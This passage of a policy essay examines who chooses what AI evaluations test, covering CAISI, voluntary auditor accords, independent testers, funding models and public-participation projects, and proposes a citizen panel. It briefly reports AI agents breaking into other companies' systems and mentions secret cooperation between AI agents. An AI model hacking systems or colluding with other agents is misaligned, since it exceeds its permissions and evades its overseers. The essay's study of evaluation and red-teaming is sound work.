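The testing centre also lost some of its freedom to publish. In June the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the order (summarised by Gizmodo). Outsiders had found those reports useful. In a letter that month, Senator Budd said the centre's work on DeepSeek's models helped businesses that want to avoid unsafe Chinese products (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

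By November the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The centre had apparently changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. An evaluator can thus be independent of developers and still depend on politicians for its topics.

### Auditors who check a company's own controls

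On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, with Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk for SpaceX, signed a voluntary accord with Trump. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company would introduce internal controls and work with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls function. The controls are supposed to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and to stop it from hacking other systems. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

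The companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also have to choose their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards.

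*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that auditors would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. This standard lets the designers decide what the auditors check. If a company never considered caste, its model can work as intended and still treat castes unequally, and an honest auditor would have nothing to report. Financial auditors similarly check a company's accounts, but they apply accounting rules that the company did not write.

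This kind of audit is still worth having. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have broken into other companies' systems, so it matters a great deal whether a developer's controls work, and its own staff may be reluctant to say they don't. But auditors cannot be expected to widen the range of values unless their contracts let them add subjects to the audit.

### Outsiders who choose their own subjects

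Many outside tests need no special access, because anyone can question a chatbot once it is on sale. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for parents, tested AI companions with Stanford researchers in 2025 and advised that nobody under 18 should use them. *DarkBench* (Kran and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts to test for manipulative design, such as whether a chatbot tries to keep people talking or favours its maker's products. A developer has little commercial reason to test whether its chatbot favours its own products.

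Evaluators who are free to choose what they test do not necessarily cover a wider range of values. In Reuel and colleagues' counts, sensitive content made up 51% of third-party entries and was also the topic developers covered most. Bias, however, ranked second among third parties and only fifth among developers. Independence seems to have shifted attention towards bias, but it did not remedy the neglect of data labour, for which the evidence is in companies' records.

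Developers sometimes adopt an outsider's test, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with the academic benchmark BBQ and with SecureBio's tests on biological threats. BBQ gave developers a particular test to run for bias, but researchers were already arguing about bias, so the benchmark can't be credited with putting it on the agenda.

Adoption also has drawbacks for the outsider, because developers can keep a test and drop some of its measures. They report BBQ's accuracy more often than its bias score, which is the measure that most directly detects stereotyping. A rating like Common Sense Media's is harder to adopt selectively, because it is a judgement of a finished product rather than a set of items a company can run. It may have more effect on parents than on a developer's test suite.

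### The case for limits on evaluators

Developers have good reasons to limit who can test their models and what they can test. A model without safeguards may explain how to make a weapon, and each extra organisation that holds a copy increases the risk of theft. When someone asks for dangerous instructions, the developer cannot tell from the request whether that person is a careful researcher or wants to use them. Testers may also learn trade secrets, and waiting for many of them to finish could delay a release that would help customers.

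These reasons apply much more strongly to some values than to others. Testing for help with biological weapons requires an unlocked model and strict secrecy. A test for stereotypes can use the ordinary product, so the main limits are money and the developer's terms of use. To assess energy use and data labour, an evaluator needs meter readings, contracts and pay records, and might not need access to the model at all. Such records can contain trade secrets, but they would not help anyone build a weapon.

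Security justifies limits on who handles an unlocked model and which details they publish. It does not explain why an evaluator allowed to test a model's knowledge of chemistry could not also check whether the model treats women and men alike. To justify that restriction, a developer would have to cite the cost and time of extra tests, which are real but much smaller obstacles.

### Protection, money, credentials and reasons

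Testers who try to make a model misbehave often have to break its terms of use. Longpre and colleagues (2024) write in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that some researchers fear being sued or losing their accounts if they do such work or publish it. They propose that developers promise not to sue good-faith testers or suspend their accounts. They consider companies' own researcher access programmes a poor substitute, partly because those programmes are not independent of the companies' interests.

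The fear they describe is an anticipated reaction, though it concerns whether to test at all more than which values to test. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues add standard forms for reporting flaws and a way to send each report to every company it may affect. They also want developers to accept reports on a broad range of flaws. Of these proposals, the last matters most for values that current tests leave out, because a programme that accepts only security flaws protects only the people who look for them.

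A safe harbour would help most with tests that require hostile prompts, such as attempts to make a companion chatbot encourage self-harm. It would help less with a test like BBQ, which uses ordinary questions, and not at all with assessing energy use or labour, because a promise not to sue doesn't give testers access to a company's records. Developers can reasonably insist that testers report dangerous findings privately first. They also need to exclude people who merely claim to be researchers, but if the developer alone decides who qualifies, it regains control over access.

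Protection does not pay anyone's salary. Esposito and Zhang give an economic reason why good benchmarks are short of money. Everybody who relies on a score benefits if the test is valid, but the test's maker captures only a fraction, α, of that benefit. If V(B) is the social value of a benchmark with validity B, and C(I) is the cost of investing I in it, then

society wants to maximise V(B) − C(I), but the maker maximises α × V(B) − C(I)

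Suppose the social value is 20 times the square root of the amount spent. Society would do best if the maker spent 100, but a maker that captures 30% of the value would spend only 9.

Their model treats validity as a single quantity, so it cannot show which subjects lose most. But α surely varies by subject. A developer will pay for a mathematics test that shows its AI system at its best, while few people will pay for a test of caste bias. A public grant or pooled money from many companies would let evaluators cover subjects that have no buyer. Esposito and Zhang favour public or quasi-public investment with independent governance.

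Whoever allocates the pool then becomes an agenda setter. If companies contribute voluntarily, they can leave when the fund supports a test they dislike, and the fund's managers will know this. A compulsory levy removes that threat but gives the government more influence, which looks like a serious drawback given CAISI's recent history. Several funds with different managers would be safer than one, and each could reserve some money for subjects that no large developer reports on.

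Accreditation, in which a recognised body certifies that an evaluator is competent and has no conflict of interest, would mainly help buyers and regulators decide whose results to trust. It could also address developers' security concerns by establishing who can safely handle an unlocked model. But an accrediting body needs agreed methods for judging applicants, so it can assess evaluators of software security far more easily than evaluators of animal welfare or manipulation. Giving access only to accredited evaluators would therefore tend to favour subjects that already have established tests. Small campaign groups might also be unable to afford the process. Requiring accreditation only for handling dangerous models would carry less risk of these effects than requiring it for all testing.

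The easiest remedy is for evaluators to keep their own register of rejected tests. A report on a new model could say which subjects the evaluator left out, and whether the reason was cost, skill, access, a sponsor's wishes or the terms of a contract. Evaluators who fear a developer may not admit it, but most could safely say that "the developer did not provide the data". If several evaluators gave that reason for the same company and subject, outsiders would know what data to press the company for.

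## Public participation: whether people choose the topics or only grade the answers

An evaluator that can choose its own topics still chooses them on other people's behalf. Since 2022, several developers and research groups have asked members of the public directly what they want from AI models. The number of participants is a poor measure of how much they decided, because a thousand people who grade answers to a company's questions may have less say over what gets tested than five people who pick the questions.

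In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on city planning, ranked forms of citizen participation as rungs on a ladder. She ranked them by how far they redistribute power to citizens, as *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) explains. For AI evaluation, a similar scale can follow the choice that organisers hand over:

| What people do | What they decide | What organisers still decide |
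|---|---|---|
| Rate answers | How well a model did | The questions, the scoring and the use of the results |
| Propose or rank principles | What counts as good behaviour | Which principles survive, and how to test them |
| Write test items | What a topic means in practice | The topic and the scoring rule |
| Choose topics | What gets tested | The quality of the test, and who relies on it |
| Decide which suite binds | Which results have consequences | Administration |

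Several of the best-known projects asked participants how models should behave, not what a benchmark should test. They are still relevant because test-writers can use a rule about behaviour to decide what to measure.

### Rating answers

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. They asked each participant to hold two ordinary conversations, two about something that reflected their values and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored each answer from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

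Participants also rated how much various qualities mattered to them, from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, and most people gave similar ratings. Ratings for alignment with values averaged 54 and varied widely. An average over such a sample is therefore a good guide to the qualities developers already test but a poor guide to the values people dispute.

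PRISM's participants chose what to talk about, but no one had committed to turning their subjects into tests. Software sorted 70% of the opening messages into 22 topics and left the rest unsorted. A subject that only a few people raised would probably have been left unsorted.

OpenAI gave people less say over the topics. For its *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts that the company had selected. They ranked four answers to each prompt, explained their rankings and wrote their own marking criteria. An AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, random rankings would agree about half the time.

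Most of the disagreement was about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some changes to the Model Spec, postponed some and rejected others. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. The 80% figure suggests that people mostly liked OpenAI's answers to the questions it chose, but it cannot show which questions they would have chosen themselves.

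### Agreeing on principles

For *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held eight discussions with 44 Americans from four groups: women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. The researchers, who worked at Google DeepMind, had already chosen toxic speech as the subject. Outside experts listed themes, a language model generated sample conversations, and the researchers picked ambiguous ones for participants to discuss. They then turned the discussions into a set of rules and compared it with three sets that developers had written. Participants could explain what offended them and why, which they could not have done through ratings alone, but those who cared more about privacy could not make it the subject.

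Collective Constitutional AI gave the public more say. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", which was then a list of principles. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that promotes public input into AI, to let the public write one. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the invitation was to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!"

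In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a sample of 1,002 American adults voted on statements about how an AI should behave and contributed 1,127 of their own. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and ones they considered irrelevant, which left 275. They removed as irrelevant a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because training on a principle could not give the model a way to report anything, so participants never voted on whether they wanted the AI to do this.

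The researchers then scored each statement by "group-aware consensus". Software divided the voters into two groups with similar opinions, and the score multiplied the two groups' support:

consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Suppose 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement. With the study's group sizes of 708 and 386, overall support is 76%, but the consensus score is only 0.38. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement needed at least 72.3% support in each group to be included. The researchers chose that cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

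A model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than one trained on Anthropic's in all nine categories of the BBQ benchmark, and did equally well in mathematics and language. But the researchers chose these tests. Participants had stressed that answers should be easy to understand, but no test measured that separately. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that tests tailored to the public's principles might have been better.

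About half of the public's ideas were already in Anthropic's constitution. From the rest, the company took one principle for the Claude 3 models of March 2024, that they should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic credits the public process for this principle in *The Claude 3 Model Family*. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list of principles with a long explanatory document. It reported getting feedback on that version from outside experts and earlier Claude models, and mentioned no public panel.

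### Writing the questions

Local test-writers can supply knowledge that existing benchmarks lack. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) found that the benchmarks it audited had less than 6% real coverage of knowledge from the Global South, and that all their archival sources were in English.

*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes Samiksha, a pilot project in India that tried to write a benchmark from the users' side. The partners, CIP, Microsoft Research India and Karya (which pays people in low-income communities for digital work), chose healthcare as the subject. Five Indian health organisations then described what people ask about, which gave the project eight topics and a ninth for everything else. Fifteen paid workers wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam.

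One worker asked whether a friend was right that wearing jeans at night makes women less likely to have children. Another said that older women at home wanted a newborn breastfed immediately, but hospital doctors prevented it. A medical exam might cover the facts, but not the family argument about them.

A group of 23 workers compared answers from three models and preferred Alibaba's Qwen3 overall. OpenAI's GPT-4o, used as an automatic judge, preferred the Indian model Sarvam-M. The workers' scores correlated with the AI judges' scores at only about 0.13, while two AI judges' scores correlated with each other at 0.40. This shows that replacing the workers with AI judges could change the winner, though it doesn't prove that the workers were right, because the researchers wrote no reference answers.

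One of the main requests from the health organisations consulted was that a chatbot begin by asking for missing details, because people often leave out something important. The pilot's format excluded this value, because it tested only single replies and its four criteria (clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness) gave no separate credit for asking.

The 2026 version is much larger, with more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and six subjects, and over 100,000 human evaluations, according to *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP). In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it was building tests on agriculture and law with Karya and CIP. It said the work would inform future models and that it intended to publish the tests. This is the closest any of these projects has come to making locally written tests part of a large developer's work,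 though Anthropic did not promise to reach any particular score.

India is also Claude's second-largest market, which gives Anthropic a commercial reason to listen. Sri Lanka ran a small version of the same process and found major gaps in how models performed there, but it is a much smaller market.

### Choosing the topics

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) runs Weval, a website where people can write a test on any subject. CIP's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* argues that no developer can foresee every use. A domestic violence support network in Mexico, for example, needs to know whether a model can sustain a counselling conversation in Spanish with a trauma survivor. Early tests on the site included ones on mental health and regional law. CIP also combines tests into overall leaderboards, so somebody still has to decide how much each community's test counts.

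For its Community-Aligned AI Benchmarks project, Aspen Digital started with the United Nations' development goals and picked food security, which international surveys rank as the public's top concern. A global survey then asks people which food problems AI should help solve, and Aspen Digital plans to work with AI developers to turn the answers into benchmark tasks.

| Project | Who set the question | Could participants add a topic? | What came of it |
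|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Academic researchers | Yes, in conversation | Open data that nobody had to act on |
| OpenAI's survey | OpenAI | No, but they could add marking criteria | Some changes to the Model Spec |
| STELA | Google DeepMind researchers | Only within toxic speech | A published set of rules |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Anthropic and CIP | Yes, if moderators accepted it | One principle for Claude 3 |
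| Samiksha | CIP, Karya and Microsoft | Yes, within healthcare in the pilot | Related tests under way at Anthropic |
| Weval | Whoever writes the test | Yes | No documented use by a regulator or large developer |
| Aspen Digital's project | Aspen Digital | Only within food security at first | Tasks still to be written when it described the plan |

None of these projects let participants decide which benchmark suite is binding. The public enquiry on European standards comes closer, since the resulting standards can carry legal weight, but outsiders can only comment, and national standards bodies vote.

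### Organisers who keep the agenda

Critics can fairly object that organisers invite the public in only after making the main choices. Large American companies set a precedent in the 1970s and 1980s when they brought users into the design of their office technology. According to *Power to the People?* (2022), this gave consumers better products but was very unlikely to empower the people who took part.

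Organisers can also influence which topics people think of. In the Samiksha pilot, a sample question about snakebites led to several questions about rat bites. Huang and colleagues started their vote with 21 of their own statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. They doubt this made a material difference, since participants soon added many more. But people had to vote on 30 statements, or all that were available, before they could write one, so everyone saw other people's statements before adding their own.

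Organisers defend supplying starting statements by arguing that leaving them out also causes problems. When Huang and colleagues ran a trial without them, participants were often confused and proposed things outside the project's scope. Organisers can reduce their influence by publishing everything that people submit. Huang and colleagues released their anonymised data, so outsiders can question how they got from the votes to a constitution.

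The remaining choice is what to do with the result. If a company rejects the public's ideas, its old rules stay in place. In the setter model, everyone else has little bargaining power when the default suits the setter.

### Who takes part, and who gets paid

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing". They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People do unpaid work for AI when they label photos to prove that they are human. Consultation is short and can be just for show, as when a city requires a workshop before it approves a building and the planners ignore what residents say. Justice requires a long partnership that benefits both sides. Sloane and colleagues think such a partnership may be impossible for a company that wants to sell one product everywhere.

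Pay has varied widely across recent projects. STELA paid participants $75 an hour, while PRISM paid £9 an hour. Samiksha paid workers 10 rupees per question, or 8,100 rupees (less than $100) for all 810 questions. The five health organisations, which had more influence over the topics, received nothing, though Hamna and colleagues plan to pay such groups in future.

The samples are also skewed. PRISM and OpenAI's survey required participants to know English, and Huang and colleagues screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. All 15 of Samiksha's question-writers were between 19 and 36, and 14 had been to university. They wrote the questions on caring for the elderly, and the oldest people in the project's target population might have asked very different ones.

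How representative the participants need to be depends on their task. If they decide which of two values should count more, they should resemble the people affected. If they look for what is missing, one person who has had a problem the topics leave out may be enough, and a varied group is better than one that exactly matches the population's proportions.

### What people can judge

Most people cannot tell whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent. Even in ordinary healthcare, Samiksha's workers found accuracy hard to judge, though they were confident about clarity and relevance. They also struggled to translate questions that required specialist knowledge, such as which vaccines go with "Penta".

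This is a good reason to have experts write and check technical tests, but not to leave the choice of topics to them, because a resident can decide that water safety matters without knowing how to test water. The larger Samiksha project divides the work roughly this way, with specialists checking a sample of the community's evaluations.

The division fails for dangers that most people have never heard of. Few people would nominate secret cooperation between AI agents unless somebody had told them about it. Organisers can brief participants first, but whoever gives the briefing then influences the result. Specialists also overlook topics, and few of them would have thought of the question about jeans.

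### The majority that repealed fair housing

In 1963 California passed the Rumford Act, which banned racial discrimination in much of the state's housing. Property owners' groups then put Proposition 14 on the November 1964 ballot. It gave owners a constitutional right to refuse to sell or rent to anyone, and about two-thirds of voters approved it. The measure overrode the existing protections and barred the legislature from passing new ones, so a majority of voters took the issue off the agenda. The US Supreme Court struck down the measure in 1967.

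Wolfinger, who had studied this referendum with Fred Greenstein, cited it as a case where wider participation protected inequality. A public vote on an evaluation suite could do the same. If most users never experience discrimination, they may prefer to spend the testing budget on coding rather than on tests for discrimination.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that Collective Constitutional AI was also a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right. A principle needed broad support in both opinion groups, so the smaller group could block it. But the software formed those groups from people who voted alike, so a minority spread across both groups, as disabled people may be, gets no such protection. The principle on disability passed because enough other people supported it.

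For a test suite, the simplest safeguard is to let the public add topics but not remove them. If the suite publishes an average, though, each new topic reduces the weight of the others. In a suite of ten equally weighted topics, discrimination counts for 10% of the average. Adding five more topics lowers that to 6.7% without anyone voting to reduce it. Publishing each topic's score separately avoids this.

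### An illustration: a panel that adds one topic a year

The following design is an illustration, and nobody has tried it in this form. A public suite gives a randomly selected panel the power to add one topic a year:

1. Anyone can nominate a topic. Organisers reject only nominations that make no sense or that the suite already covers, and they publish the ones they reject.
2. The organisers write to 10,000 random addresses and select 40 people from those who accept, balanced by age, sex, education, region and disability. No knowledge of AI is required.
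3. The panel meets for 40 hours. It hears from nominators, testing specialists and critics, and chooses some of the speakers itself.
4. Members rank the nominations in one secret ballot, so that a chair cannot steer the result through a series of votes. The winning topic joins the suite.
5. The suite's owner has 90 days to answer in writing. It must name a test and a starting date, or explain why no adequate test exists and what would change that.

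Until the test is ready, the topic appears in the published results as an empty row marked "untested", beside every model's scores. The benchmark's owner therefore can't keep the topic out of sight by doing nothing, as it normally could.

Suppose the panel chooses as a topic whether disabled people can use a model's answers. The owner might reply that it will test answers with screen-reading software from March, but can't yet test for plain language because its graders disagree too often about what counts. Readers would then know which part of the topic the benchmark leaves out and why.

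A rough budget, in which only the hourly rate comes from a real project (STELA), might look like this:

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Panel members' pay | 40 people × 40 hours × $75 | $120,000 |
| Recruitment | Letters and selection | $30,000 |
| Travel, rooms and childcare | $1,500 per person | $60,000 |
| Organisers and facilitators | One and a half full-time jobs | $150,000 |
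| Writing and checking the test | One specialist for six months, plus reviewers | $100,000 |
| **Total** | | **$460,000** |

At PRISM's rate, the panel's pay would fall to £14,400, but people who cannot afford to miss work would be less likely to come.

The panel could easily overlook a small minority. If 2% of the population shares a concern, a random panel of 40 people has only about a 55% chance of including anyone who shares it. Open nominations would help, since a group with no member on the panel could still make its case. They would also let companies and well-funded campaigns promote their favourite topics, so the panel would need to know who paid for each nomination.

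The owner could obey the rules and still defeat their purpose by writing 20 easy questions on the new topic. The nominator and a few panel members should therefore review the draft test and publish their opinion of it, a check that OpenAI's survey lacked. Adding only one topic a year is slow, so the owner's staff would still have to add tests for dangers that emerge within months.

The design depends most on the choice of suite. If no buyer, regulator or developer relies on the results, the panel's choices will only change what appears on a web page. If any of them do, the owner will come under pressure to end the panel as soon as it picks an embarrassing topic. Paying for the panel several years in advance would make it harder to end, though a determined owner could still start a new suite without one.
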